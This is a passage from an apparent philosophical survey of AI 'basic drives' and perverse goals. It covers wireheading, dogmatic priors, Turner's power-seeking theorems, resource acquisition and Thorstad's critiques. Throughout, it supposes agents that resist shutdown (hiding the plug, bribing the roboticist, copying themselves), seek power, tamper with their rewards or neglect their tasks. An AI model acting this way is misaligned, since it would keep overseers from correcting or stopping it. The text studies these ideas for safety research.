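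*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) develops that alternative. The agent uses its history of actions and observations to find the most probable model of the world, then applies its utility function to the states in that model. Suppose a robot's job is to keep a room warm. It could make its thermometer show 20 degrees, but its model would still include the heater being off, and might give a 10 per cent chance that the room is warm. If switching on the heater raises that chance to 90 per cent, the robot switches it on.

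Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but does not prove that it prevents self-delusion in general. He also says it will not work in every environment. The designer must describe what the agent should care about before the agent learns its model, and the agent may find nothing in the model that fits the description.

An agent that seeks knowledge can still waste time. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, an agent can either learn whether the alarm will ever ring or keep a display of random digits running. Some rewards for surprise make it choose the digits, although it already knows the rule that produces them and learns nothing from watching. One of these rewards closely resembles the utility function of the knowledge-seeking agent described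 by Ring and Orseau. That agent avoids the problem in their model because every possible world in it is a deterministic program.

Real learners may also behave differently from ideal ones. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The agents had three artificial needs that grew over time, and they received a reward for reducing them. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs when they had no direct way to reset these needs, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an easy action that reset all three.

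Abandoning the task was not the best way to earn the reward, although these results look like agents choosing the delusion box. An agent could earn at most 0.75 from the needs in an episode where it did not reach the goal. In every layout Metoyer checked, some route to the goal earned more than that, and in the settings with the reset action, the best route he found used it once or twice. Most of the agents kept acting almost at random instead of learning this. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents did the task in every run. The experiment shows that a learner can neglect its task even when doing it would earn more reward, so it does not confirm Ring and Orseau's argument about what ideal agents would do.

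### Certainty about a false theory

Hibbard's proposal makes an agent's behaviour depend on the accuracy of its model. An inaccurate model can cause much simpler failures than wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Omohundro's agent that is sure of the wrong physics is an extreme case of an agent with an inaccurate model.

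A very small prior probability is not a serious obstacle to learning. Suppose an agent gives the true theory a probability of one in a million and the rest to a false theory. It then makes observations that are each ten times as likely under the true theory. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten each time:

(1 / 999,999) × 10⁶ ≈ 1

After six observations, the agent thinks the theories are about equally likely. After eight, it is about 99 per cent sure of the true one. An agent that started at one in a trillion would need only six more observations to reach the same confidence.

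Viteri and colleagues note that Bayesian updating leaves a prior of exactly zero at zero. Enough evidence can correct any higher prior, so an agent that wants to be wrong should give a true claim a credence of exactly 0 instead of 0.01. It then only has to keep itself from rewriting the belief.

The agent still has to explain its observations, and doing so can spread the error to its other beliefs. Suppose it is certain of the false theory but assigns a probability of 0.001 to its instruments being faulty. It keeps getting a result that has a probability of 0.01 if the instruments work and 0.5 if they are faulty. Each result multiplies the odds of a fault by 50. After two results, the agent is 71 per cent sure that its instruments are faulty, and after three it is more than 99 per cent sure. It may then pay to replace working instruments, get the same result from the new ones, and conclude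 that they are faulty too.

If an agent observes a result that every theory it considers possible rules out, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and doesn't determine what the agent should believe next.

An agent with an ordinary goal but false beliefs about physics usually still has the basic drives, though it may act on them badly. It may guard against dangers that don't exist or collect materials for a machine that cannot work. But some false beliefs remove a drive. A chess robot would have no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it if it were certain that it would keep winning games afterward.

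### Dogmatic priors

A designer could try to avoid this problem by never assigning a possible world a probability of zero. AIXI follows this rule for every world that a computer could simulate, and assigns more probability to worlds with shorter programs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although others may do better in a particular world. How well such an agent does in the actual world can depend on its prior. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a guarantee for a related agent that depends on how much probability the prior assigns to the true environment.

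In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter show that giving every computable world some probability is not enough. The prior depends on the programming language, because the language determines how long each world's program is. In a suitable language, a very strange world has a short program. Leike and Hutter use this to construct a "dogmatic prior", which can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy.

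The construction starts with an ordinary prior and a policy, which can be a bad one. It then adds a world that looks just like the ordinary mixture of worlds for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, the added world gives a reward of zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call "hell". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer of the prior chooses a small threshold ε. The added world gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. Once the agent rescales these weights to add up to 1, they become

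added world: 1 / (1 + ε)

ordinary mixture: ε / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91 per cent sure that disobeying the policy leads to hell, where it expects no reward. Suppose the policy tells a chess robot never to leave its local club, where it wins 30 per cent of its games and gets an average reward of 0.3. It could win 60 per cent elsewhere. But even if it expected to win every game elsewhere in an ordinary world, leaving would be worth at most about 0.09, so it stays.

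Staying at the club gives the robot no evidence against the dogma. Everything it sees there is exactly as likely in the added world as under the ordinary mixture, so the probability of each stays the same however long the robot plays. Leike and Hutter proved that the policy's action is the only best one as long as the agent expects a reward above ε from following the policy. If the robot came to expect only 0.05 at the club and 0.6 elsewhere, leaving would be worth about 0.055, so it would leave.

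A single experiment might correct the dogmatic agent, because if it won a game elsewhere, it would know at once that it was not in hell. But the agent thinks the experiment is too dangerous to try. By contrast, no experiment can correct an agent that gives the true theory a probability of zero.

A prior can enforce a policy so bad that an ideal learner does worse than chance. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior enforces a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2. A dogmatic prior can also keep an agent pulling the same lever on a gambling machine or going round the same loop, as long as the agent expects some reward. The problem affects Bayesian agents that learn from rewards in general, if the designer can choose any prior weights.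 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the construction in which each ordinary world has a counterpart that punishes the agent for disobeying the policy.

One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward, which succeeds at the prediction task because the threat of future punishment doesn't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter also make an exception for a class of environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Its results there approach the best possible, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time goes on.

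They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward. For every world in which the left button gives the reward, the prior includes an equally probable one in which the right button does, so both buttons have the same expected reward. The prior does this separately for each step, so what the agent learns from one press doesn't help with the next. Every policy is therefore optimal, and what the agent does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

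One could object that nobody would choose such priors. Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind them are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to call a language natural if its programs need only a short addition to run in some standard language, and vice versa. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, adding four bits is enough to run standard programs in the dogmatic language. To run dogmatic programs in the standard language, the addition has to describe the policy and the threshold, so it can also be fairly short if these are simple. The proposal also leaves open which language should be the standard.

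Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Bad Universal Priors* points to an agent called BayesExp, whose average results approach the best possible in every computable world, whatever its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible world at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were real. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds occasional random actions to an agent related to AIXI and proves that the resulting agent becomes nearly optimal in the long run.

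Exploring can be harmful, because some of the dangers an agent considers possible may be real. BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The standard of success it meets is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap it can never leave. Even if the rewards there are very low, the agent is then doing as well as its situation allows.

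## Whether such agents are unpredictable

Omohundro gives no reason for thinking that perverse agents are unpredictable. The rest of his theory suggests one, although he never sets it out, so the following argument is a reconstruction:

1. If we don't know an agent's goal in detail, we forecast its behaviour from the basic drives.
2. An agent has all the basic drives only if surviving, gaining resources, being right about the world and keeping its goals help it get what it wants.
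3. For a perverse agent, at least one of these doesn't help.
4. So the theory gives no forecast of what a perverse agent will do.

For example, suppose a roboticist tries to unplug a robot whose goal nobody knows. The drives lead us to expect the robot to resist, but we have less reason to expect this if it might want to be turned off.

Omohundro identifies each agent on his list by its goal or its false belief, which is enough to predict how most of them will behave. The argument that such agents are unpredictable has some force when we don't know an agent's goal.

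### Forecasts without the drives

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists two bases besides the drives for predicting the behavior of an agent whose goal we haven't seen. If competent designers built the agent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they intended. If it was copied from a human brain, it may have the motives of the person whose brain was copied, although the copying could corrupt them.

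Both methods work for perverse goals. If engineers successfully train a system to seek shutdown, as Goldstein and Robinson propose, they can predict that it will shut itself down when it gets the chance. A digital copy of a smoker who wants to lose the taste for cigarettes will probably want to lose it too. We are limited to the drives only when we know nothing useful about where an agent came from.

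Even then, we can make only a rough forecast from the drives. Bostrom points out that an agent may gather resources or protect itself in ways nobody has thought of. We can predict that the chess robot will try to stay on, but not whether it will hide the plug, bribe the roboticist or copy itself to another machine.

### When a drive fails

Bostrom agrees that the drives depend on what an agent wants. An agent whose final goal is to become compassionate has a reason to change its other goals, and an agent that values ignorance of certain facts has a reason to avoid learning them.

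Agents with ordinary goals can also lack a drive. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent might change its utility function to cooperate or bargain better. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. If lacking a drive made an agent unpredictable, many agents that Omohundro wanted to keep in his theory would be unpredictable too.

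An agent that lacks one drive may still have others, like the robot that wants to be destroyed, which has other drives while it prepares. A drive can also be reversed, and a reversed drive is just as useful for predicting what the agent will do. If we know that an agent wants an empty store, we can expect it to leave the door open for thieves as confidently as we expect the chess robot to lock the door.

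We may also be able to work out an agent's goal by watching it. Suppose one robot in 100 wants to be off, and 90 per cent of those robots would walk over to their own plug as soon as they were alone. Of the other robots, only one in 1,000 would do so, perhaps to clean it. If a robot walks to its plug, the probability that it wants to be off is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

We are then 90 per cent sure of its goal and can guess what it will do next. Watching helps less if the robot first spends a month gathering computing power and avoiding suspension, because an ordinary robot might do the same. Forecasts based on the drives would be correct until the self-defeating robot destroyed itself.

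### When we know the goal

An odd goal can make an agent very easy to predict. Bostrom quotes Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. Anyone who knows this can predict that he will book a painful dental appointment for a Tuesday and regret it when the day comes, because on Tuesdays he cares about what is happening to him. If the dentist lets him, he will move the appointment to the following Tuesday.

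The table gives similar forecasts for Omohundro's five agents, assuming that we know each one's goal or false belief.

| Agent | First act | Later behaviour | Drives that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a different goal | Installs another goal, after stopping anyone who might reverse the change | Depends on the new goal | Usually all of them, in the service of the new goal |
| Wants to destroy itself | Destroys itself, or prepares if preparation improves its chances enough | None, if it succeeds | Keeping its goal, gaining resources and avoiding suspension while it prepares |
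| Wants to use up its resources | Empties its store, or lets it grow if it counts the units it burns | Keeps the store empty, or burns everything once waiting no longer pays | Efficiency in disposal; also gaining and protecting resources if it counts units |
| Wants to be wrong about the world | Finds out what is true and adopts the opposite belief | Protects the false belief if it plans ahead, or keeps switching if it doesn't | Seeking accurate information before the switch; survival if it wants to stay wrong |
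| Is sure of the wrong physics | Does what would serve its ordinary goal if the theory were true | Explains away results that contradict the theory | All of them, unless the false belief removes the reason for one |

We can predict what the agent with the wrong physics will do only if we know its belief as well as its goal. Suppose it wants to build a bridge for an 8-tonne lorry and is certain that one beam will carry 10 tonnes, when the beam will really carry 6. Someone who knows all this can predict that the agent will use one beam and that the bridge will collapse, but someone who knows only that it wants a bridge will expect the bridge to stand.

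The agent that wants only to have a different goal is the hardest to predict, because its present goal doesn't determine the next one. If 1,000 replacements have the same expected utility, then even if we know everything the agent wants and believes, we have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the one it will choose, unless we also know how it breaks ties. The choice is narrower when some replacements take more time or effort than others. If ten of the goals are already in its memory and the rest would take time to write, an agent in a hurry will choose one of the ten.

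We may still be able to predict how the agent will behave afterwards. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 goals would give it a reason to survive. If it is equally likely to choose any of the 1,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will then have a reason to resist being unplugged. The drives therefore help us predict what the agent will do after the change, even though they led us to predict wrongly whether it would keep its original goal.

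This doesn't work if the new goal values every future equally, as the hedonistic chess agent's goal does. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such an agent might care only about surviving, or might not care whether anyone shuts it down, but they leave open which.

Whether an agent resists shutdown depends partly on how it counts the time afterward. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, running forever is worth 10. If the steps after shutdown count for nothing, the agent would lose up to 10 by being shut down, so it will resist. If those steps also count as 1 each, both futures are worth 10 and it has no reason to resist. Omohundro's agent with the utility function Z gets zero either way.

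Omohundro's charge of unpredictability is correct for an agent that is indifferent between all futures. We could know its goal and beliefs completely and still not know its next move. To predict the move, we would have to look at how its program breaks ties, for example by always choosing the first action on a list.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Other writers have argued that AI systems much more intelligent than people would be "inherently unpredictable", whatever their goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) attributes this objection to Cortese among others, and answers it by distinguishing an agent's plans from their results. If you play chess against a program with enormous computing power, you can't predict its next move, because it plays much better than you do. For the same reason, you can be very confident that it will win.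 Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that Omohundro's drives likewise let us predict results.

The chess example also applies to perverse goals, provided we know them. We expect the program to win because we know it is trying to. Suppose an equally powerful program were trying to lose to an opponent who was trying to win. We couldn't say which piece it would give away first, but we could predict the result with almost as much confidence. Similarly, if we know that a very capable robot is trying to destroy itself, we can expect it to succeed even if we don't know how.

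Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim that, even if we don't know its goal, a highly capable system pursuing "some fixed goal" is likely to preserve itself, keep its goals and gather resources. This claim doesn't cover perverse agents. An agent that wants to have a different goal won't have a fixed one for long. Their formal argument, like Omohundro's argument for the drive to acquire, also fails for an agent that wants its store of resources to be empty. They allow that an agent may turn resources down if its utility function gives it a specific reason to, and a perverse goal can supply that reason.

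Their answer is also weaker for less capable agents. A poor chess program may lose while trying to win, and a clumsy robot may fail to destroy itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their model may be of little help in predicting which strategies a system with limited computation will find. Omohundro was discussing such systems when he introduced perverse agents. But this limitation makes the poor chess program just as hard to predict as the clumsy robot, so it is no reason to exclude only perverse agents.

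### Every policy is optimal for some utility function

There is a better argument for excluding some goals, and it comes from a remark that Everitt and colleagues make in passing. They observe that, at least when an agent can't modify itself, any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following it. For a policy π, the function is

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

where h is everything that has happened so far and a is the agent's latest action.

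Suppose a robot taps the table twice, turns left and then stands still forever, and its utility function gives it 1 for every step on which it follows this sequence. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 10, the highest possible. If it turned left at once instead of tapping, it would lose 1 on the first step and could get at most 9. The robot therefore maximises utility, although it seems to be achieving nothing. Everitt and colleagues use this point to argue that an agent could make any change to its policy by changing its utility function.

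The same point is central to a dispute about whether utility theory has any implications for advanced AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, attributes it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, among others. Her example is a creature that just twitches on the ground, which may have a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Shah argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so an agent can maximise utility without having a goal in the everyday sense. The comment accepts this logic but argues that it leaves out an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly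 agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complicated than he does.

So we can't predict anything from knowing that an agent maximises utility until we restrict the goals it might have. Watching the agent wouldn't help either. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at each step, and we consider every policy equally likely. Whatever it has done so far, the policies consistent with that behaviour are split equally among the ten possible next actions, so each action has a probability of one in ten. Watching the robot walk to its plug in the earlier example was informative only because we had assumed that it was either an ordinary robot or one that wanted to be off.

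To predict what an agent will do, we have to restrict its beliefs as well as its goals. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make almost any computable policy the best one for an agent that simply wants rewards. If we allow every prior, we may therefore learn very little about an agent's behavior from knowing that it has an ordinary goal.

We could let utility depend only on the state of the world and not on how the agent got there. This restriction would rule out the function that rewards following a policy. It would also prevent us from explaining Omohundro's circling driver by giving him a point for each leg of the trip, because a function that scores only the city he is in can't rank three cities in a circle. But it would still allow most perverse goals, because being switched off, having an empty store and having a different goal in memory are all states of the world.

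Other restrictions exclude some of these goals directly. Everitt and colleagues require utility to be independent of the agent's own modifications, which excludes the goal of having a different goal. Armstrong excludes other goals in *General Purpose Intelligence* to defend Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He leaves out goals that intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence, because the thesis fails for an agent that wants to be less intelligent. He also leaves out goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

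Armstrong notes that a goal can refer to the agent's intelligence indirectly. An agent might want to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. To identify such a goal, we have to know what those people want, not just whether the goal mentions the agent's intelligence. Banning every goal about the agent itself would exclude too much, including an agent that valued its own survival.

Perverse goals are odd, but a stronger reason to exclude them is that a theory that predicts what agents will do without knowing their goals has to leave some goals out, and goals that reverse the drives are obvious candidates. But if Omohundro excluded them only because they don't produce the drives, his claim that the remaining agents have the drives would be true by definition. His definition of drives as tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them carries the same risk,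 because he could say that any exception had been counteracted. To avoid this, he needs a reason for the exclusion that doesn't depend on the drives, such as evidence that perverse goals are rare or that designers and evolution seldom produce them.

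## Whether such agents are rare

Omohundro called the exceptions to goal preservation rare but didn't say in what population. How rare they are may depend on whether we count all the goals an agent could have, the goals of agents that last, or the goals of agents that designers or evolution produce. For example, a goal that makes agents vanish within a day could be common among new agents but almost absent among those running at any moment.

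### Drawing goals at random

Suppose a robot can either switch off permanently or stay on permanently in one of three rooms. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a value for each of these four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero, so each outcome, including being off, has a 1/4 probability of having the highest value. With 99 rooms, the probability for being off is 1/100.

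This seems to support Omohundro only if the robot controls which outcome it gets. If it can switch itself off for certain, but staying on would put it in one of the 99 rooms at random, then the value of staying on is the average of 99 draws, which is close to 0.5. The value of being off is a single draw, which is equally likely to be above or below that average. The robot therefore prefers to be off with probability 1/2, however many rooms there are.

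The values must also be independent. If the robot cares whether it is on but hardly cares which room it is in, all 99 rooms have nearly the same value, and the probability is again about 1/2.

By the same calculation, every other outcome is just as unlikely to rank first. Room 12 ranks first with probability 1/100, so a robot that most wants to sit in room 12 is as rare as one that most wants to be off. Rarity alone is therefore not enough reason to leave a goal out of the theory. But being off does differ from room 12 in that a robot can pass through room 12 on its way somewhere else, while it can't go on to another room after switching itself off.

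### What "most" means in Turner's theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) expresses this difference as a set of theorems about Markov decision processes. Such a process consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions would be best under most reward functions, rather than choosing a particular one.

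They count by permutation. A reward function's orbit is the set of all versions produced by rearranging which states get which rewards. If the robot's four outcomes have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 24 arrangements, and being off has the highest reward in 6 of them. The share is again 1/4, this time without assuming that rewards are drawn at random.

Turner and colleagues say that staying on is better than shutdown for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements strictly favour staying on as strictly favour shutdown. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half of the arrangements that favour one or the other. In many cases they also prove that shutdown is not better for "most" reward functions, but this requires only one orbit in which more arrangements strictly favour staying on than strictly favour shutdown.

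Every arrangement gets one vote, although Turner and colleagues note that some may be likelier than others in practice. This could matter a great deal for perverse goals, because many of them are simple. Imagine that a robot wants just one of 100 outcomes, and that we weight each goal by 2^−L, where L is the number of bits needed to describe it. If a description of being off takes 2 bits and a description of any particular room takes 7, the goal of being off has a share of

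2^−2 / (2^−2 + 99 × 2^−7) ≈ 0.24

It had a share of 0.01 when every goal counted equally.

One of the main results is that agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future tend not to stay forever in any given state if they could stay in others instead. This applies to a spot in the middle of a room as much as to shutdown, but a robot can leave the spot after a while, whereas it can avoid staying shut down only by never shutting down. In Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach only one "game over" state by going left, but thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own score.

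Turner and colleagues also give a definition of power:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

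Power is an average over reward functions, so going to the state with more power is not always optimal under most of them. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where it is a detour for most reward functions.

These theorems cover only ideal agents that know the state of their environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to a range of other agents, including some that learn. The extended theorems require roughly that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices. This deals with the objection that real agents aren't ideal, but it doesn't establish how likely each goal is.

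### Resources in a divided universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares look for conditions under which an agent will take resources from a place it doesn't care about, rather than counting goals. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can use up resources or produce them. The agent chooses the strategy that maximizes the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

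A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that produces resources and returns any it borrowed. Building solar panels is an example, because they take energy to make but later produce more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without those resources, then all of its best strategies involve taking resources from that region.

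Their "Bit Universe" is a simple example. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Flipping a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, uses one unit. Suppose there are two regions of ten bits each, all set to 0, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A but doesn't care about region B. If it leaves B alone, it has to burn five bits in A to flip the other five, which gives it a utility of 5. If it burns all ten bits in B, it can flip all ten in A, which gives it a utility of 10.

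The result also covers an agent that cares a little about the region it would strip. If the agent can get at most 100 utility from the other regions without the extra resources and 130 with them, it will take them as long as the state of the stripped region changes its utility by less than 30. If the change could be more than 30, the theorem does not apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to take resources unless their utility functions strongly discourage it. But the theorem doesn't measure how many utility functions discourage it that strongly, so "most" is their interpretation of the result.

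The goal of using up one's own resources can't be expressed in the model, because utility depends on the states of the regions and not on the agent's stock of resources. An agent with that goal is therefore not one of the exceptions. In the Bit Universe, an agent that wanted every bit to be an X would burn all twenty bits and end up with twenty units of energy it had no use for, but no utility function in the model could make it want to get rid of them.

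### Goals that the counts leave out

An agent's goals and beliefs raise the same difficulty. In the model of Turner and colleagues, rewards depend on the state of the environment, but the environment need not include the contents of the agent's memory. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent stands outside its universe, which makes self-preservation awkward to model. They suggest representing death as certain states of the universe in which the agent's only available actions have no effect.

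We can include these goals in the count by treating the robot's memory as part of the state, but this changes the result greatly. Suppose there are three rooms and the robot can store any one of ten goals, which gives 30 states, and it can lock itself in whichever state it likes best. If every state is equally likely to have the highest reward, the best state has only a 3 in 30 chance of storing the robot's present goal, so nine robots in ten would want to store a different one.

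The same thing happens with beliefs. If the robot can believe any of ten theories, only one of them true, and each combination of room and belief gets its own random reward, nine robots in ten would prefer a false belief. These calculations are illustrations, not published results, but they use the same rule that made the goal of being off look rare.

One could reasonably object that giving each possible memory its own random value is unnatural, because for ordinary goals, such as winning at chess, the contents of memory matter only as a means. But the conclusion that perverse goals are rare would then rest on a judgement about which goals are natural, rather than on counting goals.

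Being sure of the wrong physics is a defect in an agent's prior, so counting goals can't tell us how rare it is. If an agent with limited memory can consider only 1,000 theories, it gives every other theory a probability of zero. If the true theory isn't among the 1,000, the agent is certain that some false theory is true, though it may not be certain which one. The chance of giving the true theory a probability of exactly 0 would be zero if that probability were drawn at random from the numbers between 0 and 1, but an agent with limited memory doesn't assign probabilities this way.

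### Utility over whole histories

The utility functions discussed so far depend on states. Turner later studied utility functions that depend on the whole history of what happens, and found that the results change with what a history includes.

For example, a robot might have two buttons. If it presses the left one first, it shuts down, and its camera shows black from then on. If it presses the right one first, it can make a lamp light or dark at each of the next three steps. Its utility might depend only on the final state (robot off, lamp lit or lamp dark). It might depend on everything the camera shows, in which case there is one possible history after shutdown and 2³ = 8 after the right button. Or it might also depend on which buttons the robot presses, in which case there are eight histories either way if we count presses after shutdown, even though they do nothing.

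| What utility depends on | Outcomes with shutdown | Outcomes without shutdown | Share of arrangements in which shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Everything observed | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| Everything observed and done | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |

With ten steps instead of three, the shares are 1/3, 1/1,025 and 1/2. The goal of being off can therefore be extremely rare or as common as its opposite, depending on what we allow the robot's goals to be about.

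The last row assumes that the robot can still press buttons after shutdown. This makes sense if shutdown only disconnects its controls. A robot that has destroyed itself can't press anything, so it has only one history after shutdown, and the share falls back to 1/9.

Turner concluded that if utility can depend on an agent's actions in any way at all, the drives disappear and the best behaviour will tend to look like random twitching, as it does for the creature in Grace's example. He has since described his result about histories as correct but practically irrelevant to making AI systems safe. He now thinks it is misleading to treat training rewards as a trained system's goal, or to assume that real systems behave optimally.

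### From goals to agents

We can't count agents by counting goals, because an agent can have several goals at once. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

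In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad applies this point to self-preservation. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 more games, each worth 1 unit of value to it, but would lose 1,500 units by disobeying its owner's request to shut down. Surviving would help it win at chess, but resisting the request would leave it worse off overall. To know whether an agent will protect itself, we have to know all its final goals and how much weight it gives each.

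The same is true of perverse goals. If the robot also valued being off at 200, it would still stay on for the sake of 1,000 games when nobody had asked it to shut down. A robot can therefore have a perverse goal without ever acting on it. Such robots could be fairly common. If one final goal in 100 is to be off, and a robot has ten goals drawn independently, the chance that at least one of them is to be off is

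1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10

In another of his objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If there are three rooms and 97 Dreamland states, a Dreamland state ranks first in 97 per cent of arrangements.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two unattractive choices. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could make them harmless by telling them about it. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all these states are much alike and value them similarly, then we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. He has some sympathy for the second answer, but anyone who gives it must also account for how similar the outcomes of staying on are. The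 1/100 figure for being off depended on treating 99 rooms as 99 independent chances to find something better.

He also doubts that we can learn anything about how an agent is likely to behave by permuting its values. He imagines having to choose between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. We can write down a version of him with the two values swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder as options, 18 of the 24 arrangements of his values favour a crime, but the chance that he will commit one hardly changes.

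Thorstad argues against the fear that AI systems will seize power and resist shutdown, but his objection also weakens the claim that perverse goals are rare, because both conclusions depend on counting arrangements. If 18 arrangements out of 24 don't make crime likely, the same count doesn't make it likely that a robot will want to stay on.

One response is to count only the goals an agent could plausibly have. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, counts the reward functions that fit everything an agent did in training. It then considers a new situation in which the agent can shut down or reach any of n states it could keep returning to. Under some simplifying assumptions, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, at most one in ten would favour shutdown.

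Thorstad objects that this treats all the reward functions that fit the training as equally likely. He compares the agent to someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. The person has never had to decide whether to steal one, but their experience with other animals and other people's property makes them unlikely to steal it. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may well do so in a new one.

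Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power only "in the absence of prior information", and that we do have such information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theorems to cases in which only some reward functions are plausible. This makes the count more realistic, but the theorems still can't determine which reward functions are plausible.

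J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) challenges the drives themselves. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but that very few instrumental goals are useful to almost all agents unless we assume more about what those agents want. Taking power away from people could close off an agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Thorstad also cites Sharadin (2025) as a critic of the argument from instrumental convergence.

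If Gallow is right, agents that lack some of the basic drives are more common than Omohundro thought. But this wouldn't make perverse agents common, because a perverse agent wants to get rid of the resources it has, and an agent with no reason to gather resources may just leave them alone.

### Agents that last

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible, not how common they are. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

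Bostrom compares the thesis to David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was wrong, a sufficiently intelligent agent might realise that it had no good reason to destroy itself and lose the wish to do so. Perverse goals would then become rarer as intelligence increased. But he argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. For example, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs.

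Bostrom noted, before Häggström raised the same problem, that a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not remain intelligent for long if it can modify itself. Such a mind is possible, but we are unlikely to find one that has been intelligent for years.

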